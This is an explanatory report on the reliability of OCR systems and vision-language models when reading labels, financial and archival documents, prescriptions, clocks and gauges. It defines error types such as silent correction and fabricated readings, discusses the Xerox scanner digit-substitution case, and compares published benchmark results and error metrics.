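# Reliability Requirements and Audits for AI Models That Read Text, Time and Measurements from Images

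## What is a consequential reading task, and what counts as a fabricated reading?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and generates text. One everyday use is reading, as when a person photographs a label, a form or a dial and asks a question about it. Computers have long done part of this work with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into machine-readable text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) report in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* that practitioners increasingly replace older OCR software with VLMs, because a single model can recognise the text, work out the layout and answer questions about the document.

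Most reading errors cost little. A mistranscribed line in a restaurant menu leads to a surprise at dinner. A reading task is consequential when someone acts on the reading and may be unable to check it, and the reasons why checking fails differ from case to case:

- A person with poor eyesight points a phone at a box of tablets and asks for the dose. The print is right there, but this person cannot read it.
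- An accounts department takes account numbers from photographed invoices and pays them. A clerk could compare each number with the image, but thousands arrive every week, and a wrong digit in an account number looks like any other digit unless the number includes a check digit.
- A technician photographs a pressure gauge and the software logs a value. An engineer elsewhere opens or closes a valve on the strength of that value, and by then the needle has moved.

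A field is an item to be read, such as the dose or the account number. An error in a field is a critical error if it can lead to a harmful decision by itself.

### How an OCR pipeline reads, and how a VLM reads

A conventional OCR system is a chain of separate programs. Layout analysis finds the columns, tables and blocks on the page. Text detection draws a box around each line or word. A recogniser converts the contents of each box into characters, and a last step joins the strings in reading order. Early systems cut out every character and classified it by hand-designed features, as Gardella, Mariño and colleagues recount in *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of transcription in a Uruguayan archive. Neural networks now do the recognition, but most systems are still chains, so an early mistake carries through to the end. If detection misses a line, no later step can restore it.

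A VLM has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. They work in this order:

1. The encoder, a neural network trained on images, divides the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what each patch looks like.
2. The connector converts these vectors into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The results are visual tokens, and they enter the language model together with the tokens of the user's question.
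3. The language model, acting as a decoder, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or a digit or two). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

In symbols, if *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the model assigns the whole answer the probability

P(*y* | image, question) = ∏ₜ P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, image, question).

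Every factor in this product depends on both the marks in the image and the regularities of language that the model learned in training. These nearly always agree on crisp, ordinary print, but they can disagree on a faint or odd passage. The finished text doesn't show which of them produced a given digit.

Context can help a VLM recover a half-erased word that a character recogniser would garble, but it can also lead the VLM to read the typo "prbolem" as "problem", an example from Lee and colleagues. They describe conventional recognisers as having essentially no expectations about language, and the two they tested restored none of the scrambled words in their English documents to the normal spelling.

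The two designs also differ in what ties the output to the page. In a pipeline, each string comes from a particular box. A VLM generates one stream of text, and no step requires each word to correspond to a region of the image. Many recent tools sold or published as "OCR" are VLMs trained specially for documents, so a product's name does not reliably indicate which design it uses.

### Four kinds of error

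A reading system can make four kinds of error on a medicine label with worn print, a spelling mistake and an expiry date that has rubbed off.

| Kind of error | On the label | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| Visual misrecognition | "100 mg", with a worn last digit | "108 mg" |
| Omission | "Do not crush" | nothing |
| Silent correction | "Take one tabelt" | "Take one tablet" |
| Fabricated reading | a blank smear where the date was | "06/2027" |

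Visual misrecognition is the classic OCR mistake of confusing similar shapes. An omission can be anything from a missing decimal point to a missing page. In the Uruguayan documents, VLMs sometimes skipped the beginning, middle or end of a text. They also sometimes got stuck repeating text endlessly, often where the page had a long row of dots.

Silent correction is a change that the system makes to the written text without disclosing it. The change often improves the text, but this is a problem for anyone who needs the original. An auditor checking an invoice whose total does not match its items needs the wrong total, as printed. Users also cannot reliably reverse the corrections, because they may not be systematic. Gardella and colleagues found that one model corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged.

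A fabricated reading is plausible output that has no direct visual support in the image or contradicts what the image shows. This follows Gardella and colleagues' working definition of "hallucination", which covers linguistically plausible text; the field has no agreed definition. Under their definition, reading a degraded "e" as a "c" is a recognition error, while supplying a fitting word that is nowhere on the page is a hallucination. Their examples include names added to a clearly printed list, and one person or country swapped for another where the print was legible. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish filling a gap where the evidence is gone from overriding clearly visible characters because they form an improbable word.

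Read literally, the definition of a fabricated reading also covers silent correction, because "tablet" contradicts the "tabelt" on the label. Silent correction is still worth distinguishing from fabrication because correcting a spelling, unlike inventing a date, usually preserves the meaning.

Fabricated numbers are harder to identify than fabricated words. Linguistic plausibility helps to separate a garbled word from an invented one, but almost any string of digits is plausible. If "100 mg" comes back as "200 mg", the output alone doesn't show whether the encoder confused two shapes or the decoder supplied a common strength. Investigators can check whether the print was legible, or run several models on the same patch. Gardella and colleagues found that different models produced different words for one unreadable region, and took this as a sign that the words came from learned language patterns.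 Lee and colleagues printed documents with deliberately altered words. They counted an output as rewritten only if it matched the original word, which appeared nowhere on the page, and treated outputs within two character edits of the printed form as ordinary noise. This test works well for words but is much less useful for a dose or an account number, which often has no "expected" value to restore.

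The cause of a wrong dose makes no difference to the person taking the tablets, so a test of whether a system is safe to use should count every wrong dose. The engineers who have to fix the errors should be the ones to classify them.

### The Xerox scanners

Even machines without a language model can put believable wrong numbers on a page. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes the best-known case. In July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel used a Xerox office machine to scan a construction plan that gave each room's area in a box. In the scan, a room of about 22 square metres lay beside a visibly larger room labelled 14. Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the machine was supposed to store a plain picture. One Xerox model produced the same wrong figures every time, and another produced different ones on each of three runs. In a separate cost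 table, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed only because the figures in such tables normally ascend.

The false digits were sharp and well formed because they were copies of real digits from elsewhere on the page. The scanners stored pages in JBIG2, an image format designed for scanned text. To save space, software that writes JBIG2 files can cut a page into small segments, group those that look alike, and store one representative of each group, which then replaces every segment in that group. If the grouping is too loose, a 6 can be grouped with the 8s and appear as an 8. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each segment and its representative, which corrects such mistakes. Kriesel could not inspect the source code, but he concluded that Xerox's machines had skipped this correction, and he blamed the encoding rather than the format.

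Xerox first recommended the factory default quality level, "higher", and pointed to a notice in the device's settings warning that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals" at the "normal" level. On 7 August Rick Dastin, writing for Xerox in *Update on Scanning Issue*, assured customers that they would see no substitution at the factory defaults. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the default quality level. On 11 August Dastin conceded that a software bug could cause substitutions even in the highest quality mode. Xerox (2013) still tied the problem to "stress documents", with small type, stray pixels or a history of repeated scanning. Kriesel disputed this because the machines had also replaced small characters that were perfectly readable on paper. The first patches came on 22 August, and *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (Dastin, 2013) announced a second wave five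 days later. By Kriesel's account, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

According to the PDF Association, an industry body, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) responded by barring federal agencies from using pattern-matching compression for legally relevant scans from 16 March 2015, and a Swiss archiving body adopted a similar requirement. BSI (2017), the 2017 edition of the guideline for organisations that destroy paper after scanning it, forbids this family of methods under the name "symbol coding". According to the guideline, a faulty implementation like Xerox's may swap characters, but even a correct one cannot give the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original. The explicit ban may not have lasted in that form. BSI's *Ersetzendes Scannen (RESISCAN) Anlage P* (2020),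 the checklist for auditors, requires only that the compression be suitable, and BSI issued a newer version of the guideline in December 2024.

The scanners substituted digits that looked alike, whereas a VLM may substitute text that is likely. In either case, the user sees a clean, credible figure with no sign of damage. In Kriesel's two examples, the size of the neighbouring room or the order of the column revealed the error, but an isolated account number has no surrounding information to check it against.

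The case also shows that the definition of a fabricated reading, which compares the output with the image, does not cover errors in the image itself. A VLM that read Kriesel's cost table from the scan and returned "85" would have read the image faithfully, but the figure would still be wrong. Anyone who acts on a reading depends on the camera, the scanner and the compression as well as on the model.

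### Measuring the errors

The usual score for a transcription is the character error rate (CER). An evaluator counts the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that would turn the output into the true text, and divides by the number of characters (N) in the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N.

The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words. Both measures weigh every error equally, so they are a poor guide to performance on consequential tasks. If a system misreads "100 mg" as "200 mg" on a 400-character label and gets everything else right, its CER is only 0.25%, but the patient takes double the dose. A second system that drops eight commas and doubles four letters in the instructions has a CER of 12/400, or 3%, but gets the dose right. A buyer who ranked the two systems by CER would choose the one that misread the dose. Gardella and colleagues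 make the same criticism about changed names, which can alter a document's meaning while barely affecting either score.

The scoring method can also hide errors. Evaluators normally clean up both texts before comparing them, to avoid penalising stray formatting. If that step removed all punctuation, "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" would count as identical.

Field accuracy is closer to what the user needs. It is the share of fields whose value is correct, under a rule fixed in advance for what counts as the same value (for instance, whether "0.1 g" may stand for "100 mg"). Gardella and colleagues recommend something similar for archives, with names, dates and identifiers scored separately. If doses and batch numbers are pooled, a good score on batch numbers can hide a bad score on doses, so critical fields need their own score. Accuracy can also be high per field but mediocre per document. If a page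 has ten fields, each read correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, only about 90% of pages (0.99¹⁰) are free of error.

All of these measures assume that the system answers every time. It may also abstain, which means declining to give a reading and passing the item to a person or another system. Two further measures then apply:

- coverage = readings released / items submitted
- selective risk = wrong readings released / readings released

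Suppose a pharmacy submits 1,000 labels. The system releases 900 readings, of which 9 are wrong, and sends the other 100 labels to a pharmacist. Coverage is 90% and selective risk is 1%. A stricter setting might release only 200 readings, all correct. Observed selective risk would fall to zero, but coverage would fall to 20% and the pharmacist would have to read 800 labels. Because it is easy to improve either number by worsening the other, neither means much alone.

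An omission without a warning counts as a wrong reading, not an abstention, as when "Do not crush" is missing from the output and nobody is alerted. The count should also include outright failures. Lee and colleagues excluded documents on which a model refused, looped or otherwise failed in any of their test conditions, which was sensible for comparing how altered text affects different models. A hospital or bank that calculated coverage this way would leave out documents that its own staff would have to read.

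## How often do current models misread or invent text in documents and on labels?

Published error rates for VLMs range from a few words in 70,000 to at least one wrong figure, unit or name on most of the pages tested. Much of this variation comes from differences in the material and the model, but a good deal comes from what the evaluators chose to count. Most of the rates below are for small or freely downloadable models, or for commercial models that now have successors, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to the exact error rate of the newest systems.

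### The typical page and the failed page

The Uruguayan archive that supplied several examples of fabricated readings is also a hard test of transcription accuracy. It holds over 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports from the military dictatorship of 1973–1985, and human rights investigators rely on it. Uruguay's national human rights institution released 175 of these pages for research. Gardella and colleagues tested four conventional OCR systems and 13 VLMs on them. They ran one VLM both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model generates intermediate text before its answer, for a total of 18 configurations. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only software that runs locally, which ruled out the large commercial models.

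| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Surya-OCR | Document VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Conventional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Document VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% |
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |
| EasyOCR | Conventional OCR | 20.70% | 25.41% |

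On half of the pages, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode got at most 1.72% of the characters wrong, which is excellent for worn microfilm. For the mean to reach 11.17%, the other half must average at least 20%. We can't tell from the median and mean how the errors are spread over that half. CER can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors, so a page on which the model repeats a phrase endlessly can score far above that. Ten such pages with a CER of 170% each would add 9.7 points to the mean, while thirty pages with a third of the text missing would add about 6. To tell these cases apart, an archive needs the share of pages with a CER above some limit.

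The choice of average also changes the ranking. Qwen in reasoning mode comes first of 18 by median CER but tenth by mean CER, behind two conventional systems, DocTR and PP-OCRv5. The medians largely support Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that VLMs consistently beat conventional OCR on the standard scores, but the mean CERs do not. Qwen does beat DocTR on mean word error rate, at 15.12% against 31.43%.

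When Gardella and colleagues read the transcriptions themselves, they found four recurring failures:

- **Incomplete transcription.** The model skips a passage or falls into a loop. This is the failure that CER registers best, and it probably accounts for much of the gap between mean and median.
- **Orthographic normalisation**, or silent correction. Surya-OCR did this less than the other VLMs, but it often resolved unclear Spanish words into English ones.
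- **Spurious additions**, such as the extra names in a list. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them not to invent missing text and gave them a marker for illegible passages. Most of the VLMs shown on one unreadable patch produced plausible words anyway.
- **Semantic substitution**, such as one person or country swapped for another. The replacement is of the right kind and fits the grammar, so nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

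Gardella and colleagues argue that names and dates are especially prone to error because the surrounding words do little to determine them. A sentence about an arrest reads equally well with any surname and any day of the month. Replacing a six-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most 0.3 points to that page's CER, so a page with a false name on a list of detainees can easily be among the "good" half. The number of pages with a false name is unknown because the analysis of the four failures relies on examples rather than counts.

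### Corrections and their side effects

On damaged microfilm it is often hard to tell whether a model misread a word or overrode it. Lee and colleagues removed that doubt by planting errors in sharp, clean print. (The KIE-HVQA benchmark does the reverse, and blurs or covers characters that were correct.) They laid out web text in English, Chinese and Korean as 1,455 single pages and altered about 5% of the characters on each page. They did this in up to three ways:

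- scrambling the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd";
- swapping in look-alike letters, as in "stsndord";
- replacing every letter at random, as in "xkpmewqi".

Fifteen systems transcribed the altered pages and the originals. The altered text was the answer key, so a system that returned "standard" made an error.

Word error rates on clean English print were low, ranging from 0.14% to 3.04%. Scrambling raised them by less than 0.2 percentage points for the two conventional systems, DocTR and Tesseract, but by 1 to 3.4 points for most general-purpose VLMs and by 6.9 points for the worst, InternVL3.5-4B. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception among the VLMs, with a rise of only 0.13 points.

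Qwen3.5-4B put the original word back in 27% of its errors on scrambled words. The paper's discussion at one point treats this figure as the share of all scrambled words that the model rewrote, but Lee and colleagues made explicit in an earlier, shorter version of the study that it is a share of errors. Multiplying it by the model's error rate on scrambled words gives a rough estimate of how often the model restored the original across all scrambled words.

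| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.15% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 59% | 2.8% |
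| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46% | 4.8% |

Even the models that corrected the most words transcribed the great majority of scrambled words as printed, but the rate of correction depends on the task and the word. When Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word, it corrected 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters. It corrected none of the random strings, which resemble no real word. It corrected 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more.

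Scrambling had a larger effect on the words left unaltered. Qwen3.5-4B got 0.35% of words wrong on the original English pages, but 2.18% of the unaltered words wrong on the scrambled pages. A typical page had about 600 words, some 44 of them scrambled. On average, the model restored one scrambled word every three pages and made about ten extra errors per page elsewhere in the text. The averages don't show whether these errors were spread evenly or concentrated in a few pages. Accuracy on clean pages didn't predict the effect, since Gemini 3 Flash had the same 0.35% error rate on clean pages but its rate for unaltered words rose only to 0.41% on the scrambled ones.

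Explicitly instructing Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything cut the rise in error rate from scrambling by about half, from 2.04 to 1.07 points, but raised its error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Turning on reasoning brought no clear further benefit.

These findings have two limits that matter for consequential tasks. Conventional OCR kept its advantage only in languages it handles well. Tesseract, for example, got 40% of Korean words wrong before anyone altered them. Lee and colleagues also planted errors only in words made up entirely of letters, so their results don't directly measure errors in reading a dose or an account number.

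Planted typos are also far denser than those in ordinary documents. The DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing, tested nine tools on real text in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* The test used a single 317-page document, the final report of a Canadian commission of inquiry into a mass shooting. The comparison covered about 70,000 words of prose, and the two million in the title appears to count the same words many times, since most of the tools ran repeatedly.

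Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 made four real errors when copying text from a report, although its initial score showed 3.34% of the words as wrong. The testers checked the differences against the printed page and found that most came from faults in their answer key, which they had taken from the text stored inside the PDF. That text turned "COVID" into "COvID" and kept the hyphens of words broken across lines. Three of Gemini's errors were silent corrections or respellings, such as "theme" changed to "them" where the report had a typo, and the fourth was a wrong surname, "Mac" for "Mae". In five further runs with a stricter instruction to copy verbatim, Gemini made between zero and two deviations per run.

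That is an error rate below one word in 10,000. Other tools made errors about as rarely, but some of theirs were much worse:

- Mistral OCR changed "Portapique", the community where the shootings began, to "Portuguese". It did so in all five runs, three to five times per run.
- Equalify Reflow, which has a language model edit the output of a first program, turned Highway 4 into Highway 2 in one run of five. In another run it changed "reading about the shootings" to "hearing about the shootings".
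- Marker replaced "denturist", a real occupation, with "dentist" in all seven runs.
- PaddleOCR-VL dropped the hour from "11:30" in some runs and changed "disserved" to "dissolved".

ABBYY FineReader, a conventional system, made none of these substitutions. After the testers added French to its language settings, its only remaining error was a missing stroke in the Norwegian name "Utøya".

Comparing several runs can catch only errors that vary between them. It would have exposed "Highway 2", which appeared once, but not "Portuguese", which the tool returned every time. A blind reader listening to the result would be unable to check it against the page. The test also left out tables and any block of text shorter than 100 characters, to avoid false alarms from layout. The low error rate therefore applies to running prose, but not to the tables and short blocks where documents tend to put totals,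 dates and reference numbers.

### Figures, units and contract terms

In *FinCriticalED*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the items that a prose comparison leaves out. Their benchmark, which they have since extended to 2026 models, has 859 pages from financial filings, credit agreements, tax forms and similar documents. Four annotators marked 9,481 facts on these pages: numbers, dates and periods, currency and scale units, names of companies and other reporting parties, and accounting terms. A fact counts as correct only if the model reproduces every detail that determines its meaning. For example, accountants write minus 1,200 as "(1,200)", so an output of "1,200" is wrong.

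Thirteen systems transcribed the pages. He et al. scored the output by the share of facts preserved and by ROUGE-1, a standard measure of how many words two texts share. For six of the systems, financial experts also reviewed about 50 pages each and counted those with at least one wrong fact.

| System | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Facts correct | Pages with a wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 97.2% | – |
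| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.0% | 96.9% | 15.7% |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 94.6% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 94.7% | 92.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.1% | 89.7% | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 81.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 83.5% | 65.7% | 74.5% |

Word overlap separates very weak systems from the rest but is of little use beyond that. Qwen3.5-397B scores slightly higher on it than Llama 4 Maverick, yet it loses about 10% of the facts, compared with 3% for Llama. Averages over all facts can also mislead. MinerU2.5 preserved 98.8% of the numbers but only 54.1% of the currency and scale units, so a reader may see "4.2" without knowing whether it means thousands or millions. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the units right but only 66.8% of the numbers.

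The last column would matter most to an accounts department. Llama, one of the best systems in the test, got 96.9% of the annotated facts right, but a page has 11 of them on average. If errors were independent, about 29% of pages would contain at least one. The experts found errors on 15.7% of pages, or roughly one in six, which suggests that errors cluster on difficult pages, particularly those that mix text and tables. Clustering helps a reviewer who can identify the difficult pages in advance.

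Small differences between the leading systems deserve little weight. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether each fact had survived, with a rule that overrode its verdict when the text matched exactly. Its verdicts agreed fully with a human expert's on 95% of the outputs checked, but these were only 45 outputs from three systems. The half-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is well within the error such a judge could make. The study also counts every wrong fact as a critical error, whether or not it would change anyone's decision.

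One common safeguard is to run conventional OCR first and give the VLM both the page image and the transcript. Mahfouz's *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* audited this safeguard on legal material with two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. On 217 questions about commercial contracts, the transcript raised accuracy by a net 10.6 points for Qwen and 30.4 points for InternVL3. The gain came from questions the models had failed with the image alone. On questions they had already answered correctly, the transcript lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

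Mahfouz then altered three characters at a time in the numerical clauses of the transcript and left the image unchanged. Accuracy rose by 10.1 and 29.5 points, almost as much as before, and Mahfouz concludes that the models treat a tampered transcript as authoritative. The scores alone support a weaker claim, because copying an altered figure should have lowered accuracy if a question depended on that figure. They show that the tampering had little effect on accuracy, so a firm that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed it.

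The benefit did not extend to other documents. On scanned forms, a clean transcript reduced accuracy by 5.2 points. On Korean criminal cases, a Korean transcript led Qwen to answer largely in English, and the share of Korean script in its output fell from 84% to 33%. Mahfouz traced this to four of Qwen's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input influence each new word. Disabling them restored much of the Korean, but this did not work on InternVL3.

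### Medicine labels and prescriptions

Evidence on medicine labels is thinner and older. Thetbanthad, Sathanarugsawait and Praneetpolgrang (2025), in *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification*, photographed 100 prescription labels from Thai public health facilities with various phones and in varying light. They compared a two-step system, in which EasyOCR extracted the text and the language model Qwen2-72B interpreted it, with the VLM of the same family working directly from the photograph. The two-step system named the right drug on all 100 labels and the VLM on 96. (The abstract gives 94% accuracy for the two-step system, a figure that does not match the results table.)

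The perfect record on drug names was easier to achieve because both systems could consult a reference list of the drugs in the collection. Scores for the factual correctness of the whole answer, including dosage and timing, were lower, at 0.83 for the two-step system and 0.69 for the VLM. Thetbanthad and colleagues give no separate error rate for doses, so readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the errors were dangerous. Qwen2 is also several generations old.

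*Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviews 91 studies published since 2016. Most of the systems predate VLMs or don't use them. They detect and classify pills by appearance, and only nine of the studies rely mainly on reading text. Three of the review's results are still useful here.

In a hospital collection of about 34,000 images, Tesseract recognised the text in 52% of cases and Keras-OCR in 83%. Correcting the recognised words afterwards raised these figures to 78% and 92%. Expectations about language can lead a VLM to override a legible word, but they clearly help when the recogniser is weak.

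A second system, GO-PILL, read the characters stamped on pills with a combined accuracy score of 82%, but its first guess at the pill's identity was right only 47% of the time.

In its developers' own evaluation, a pill detector built with Microsoft's Azure Custom Vision found 95.1% of the pills, and 98.7% of its identifications were right. In an external clinical evaluation, these figures fell to 71.4% and 83.1%. The detector did not read text, but Sachin and Karthikeyan found that external validation is rare across the whole field, so most published accuracy figures on medicines have not been checked in this way.

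Two recent studies examine how VLMs read handwritten prescriptions. In November 2026, the developers of an on-device prescription reader switched to Qwen2-VL-2B, a model small enough to run on the user's own device. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) reports dosing errors on 6 of the 72 medications that the new version matched, or on 3 of 51 under a stricter filter. In one of those three, the OCR step had placed the dosing lines for two drugs after the second drug, a layout mistake that can occur even if every character is read correctly. The error rates exclude medications that the system missed entirely. Most of the improvement in reading the handwriting came from rotating the cropped images properly, not from the new model.

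The other study tested frontier models, the most capable ones available. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, collected prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India and gave each model only the image and a list of fields to fill in, in three separate runs. They refused to merge the results into one accuracy figure. Instead they report four:

- how much of the prescription the model got right;
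- how much it invented, with made-up drugs counted apart from made-up clinic details;
- whether it attempted fields that were hard to read and left absent ones blank;
- how well it held up on the hard fields, reported only where there were enough of them to support a number.

No model came first on all four measures, so a pharmacy that wants the fewest invented drugs may need a different model from one that wants the most complete record.

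Two scoring rules in *RxScribe Bench* are debatable. The first counts a blank as a miss if a human annotator could make out the entry, however blurred. This is a fair measure of reading ability, but it penalises a model for leaving a doubtful dose to a pharmacist. The second includes a wrong active ingredient in the most serious class of invention, although doctors rarely write the ingredient down and the model has to infer it from the brand name. A high count in that class may reflect poor knowledge of drugs as much as misreading.

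### Have the models improved?

Newer models are plainly more accurate on average, and some also lose less accuracy when the text is unusual. On the clean English pages from Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 2.46% of words wrong, and scrambling the text added another 0.97 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures are 0.34% and 0.13 points.

In other tests, average accuracy has improved without a matching drop in serious errors. In the Qwen3.5 family, the error rate on clean pages fell from 0.39% for the smallest model to 0.17% for one more than thirty times its size. The penalty for scrambled text fell only from 1.80 to 1.44 points, and the second-smallest model had the lowest penalty. Reasoning mode improved Qwen 3.6's median result on the Uruguayan microfilm but worsened its mean. GPT-5 preserved 10 points more of the facts in financial documents than GPT-4o did, but experts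 found a wrong fact on 58% of its pages, against 53% for GPT-4o. With only about 50 pages per model, that difference is not statistically significant.

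## How well do they read clocks, gauges and instrument displays?

A printed dose is already a string of characters, so a system only has to copy it. A clock or a pressure gauge shows a position, and the reader has to turn that position into a number. This takes three steps: find the pointer, estimate its angle (or, on a thermometer, its place along a line), and map the result to the scale. For a dial with evenly spaced marks, the last step is

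value = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × (θ − θ₀) / (θ₁ − θ₀),

where θ is the pointer's angle and the scale runs from v₀ at angle θ₀ to v₁ at angle θ₁. On a gauge that covers 0 to 10 bar in 270 degrees, a pointer 108 degrees from the start shows 4 bar. Misjudging the angle by 5 degrees shifts the reading by about 0.2 bar. Miscounting the small marks between 4 and 5 can also give a wrong value, even if the angle is right.

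A clock is harder to read than a gauge with one pointer because it has two or three hands on the same dial, each with its own scale. The minute hand moves 6 degrees per minute and the hour hand moves half a degree. The reader has to tell the hands apart and know that the hour is the numeral the hour hand last passed, which isn't always the nearest one.

### ClockBench

Alek Safar built ClockBench to test how well AI models read clocks. It has 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored dials or coloured backgrounds. For each clock, the model must read the time, add or subtract some time, rotate a hand, and convert to another time zone, which makes 720 questions in all. Thirty-seven of the clocks show an impossible time, which the model should point out. Safar keeps the full set private so that developers can't train on it.

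At the launch in September 2025, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Models that got the time right almost always answered the other three questions correctly, so the difficulty was in reading the dial, not in the arithmetic.

By March 2026 the best score had risen to 50.6%, for GPT-5.4 High, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report's chapter summary gives 50.1%, but its detailed account and chart give 50.6%. That figure corresponds to 91 of 180 clocks, while no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%.

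Part of the rise seems to come from a change in scoring. A later ClockBench leaderboard lists the same Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9%. The launch scores correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of the 143 that showed a possible time (13.3% is 19 of 143), while the later scores correspond to whole numbers out of all 180. The later scores therefore probably include credit for recognising impossible clocks. If so, the fairer comparison is 18.9% to 50.6%, which is still a large gain in half a year.

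Progress was uneven across models. In the same chart, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%. Reasoning did not reliably help either. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4%, while its reasoning version scored 14.4%. All of these scores predate the models released since March 2026.

### Two minutes off, or three hours

A percentage of correct answers can't distinguish a near miss from a wild error. If a clock shows 3:00, then "3:02" and "12:15" both fail an exact-match test. The size of the error separates them. For two times *a* and *b*, in minutes on a 12-hour dial, it is the shorter way round:

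error = min(|*a* − *b*|, 720 − |*a* − *b*|).

| Clock shows | Reading | What went wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 3:02 | Minute hand's angle slightly misjudged | 2 min |
| 7:45 | 8:45 | Nearest numeral taken as the hour | 60 min |
| 3:00 | 12:15 | Hands swapped | 165 min |
| 12:20 | 4:00 | Hands swapped | 220 min |

The first row is a made-up example. The next two come from *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), a blogger's experiments on two Claude models. The last is from *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), in which a model read clocks people had drawn in a cognitive test. The two hands in that drawing were about equally long. When the hands are the same length, 12:20 and 4:00 differ by only 10 degrees in the position of one hand, so a reading that swaps the hands can look consistent.

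When ClockBench launched, the median error was 3 minutes for people, an hour for the best model, and about three hours for the weakest models. Random guessing would also give a median error of about three hours, because an error on a 12-hour dial can be anything from zero to six hours.

Averages can also mislead, as Fu, González and colleagues (2025) showed in a controlled experiment in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. They gave GPT-4.1 computer-drawn clocks at 150 random times, first with a standard design, then with a distorted dial, then with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads. They also fine-tuned the model by training it further on 300 clocks of each design.

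| Clock design | Mean error | Mean error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 min | 0.6 min |
| Distorted dial | 23 min | 13 min |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 min | 48 min |

The 62-minute mean combines two different groups of readings. The model mixed up the hands on 45 of the arrowhead clocks, where its average error was 168 minutes. It kept them apart on 99 and was off by 15 minutes on average. The cause was unclear for the other six. Fewer than a third of the clocks accounted for more than four fifths of the total error. As with the archive pages, reporting the share of readings beyond a stated limit reveals such a group, and a buyer can then sort errors into severity classes.

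Even when GPT-4.1 told the hands apart, it misjudged the angle of the arrowhead clock's hour hand by 7.3 degrees on average, compared with 2.4 degrees on the standard clock. But when the researchers showed an hour hand alone, the shape made little difference, with an error of 8.1 degrees for the arrowhead hand and 6.5 for the standard one. Fu and colleagues suggest that difficulty with one part of an image can worsen a model's performance on the rest.

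### Pointers that stop short of their labels

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* also tested whether models could read a pointer without a clock. Each image showed a half-circle with letters every 10 degrees and a single line from the centre, and the models had to name the letter the line pointed at. Each model had 185 trials at each line length.

| Pointer length | Claude Opus 4.7 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct |
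|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Three quarters | 51% | 47% |
| Half | 53% | 27% |

Opus sometimes chose a letter at the opposite end of the scale when the pointer was shorter. An hour hand usually stops well short of the numerals, so this weakness could explain many misread hours.

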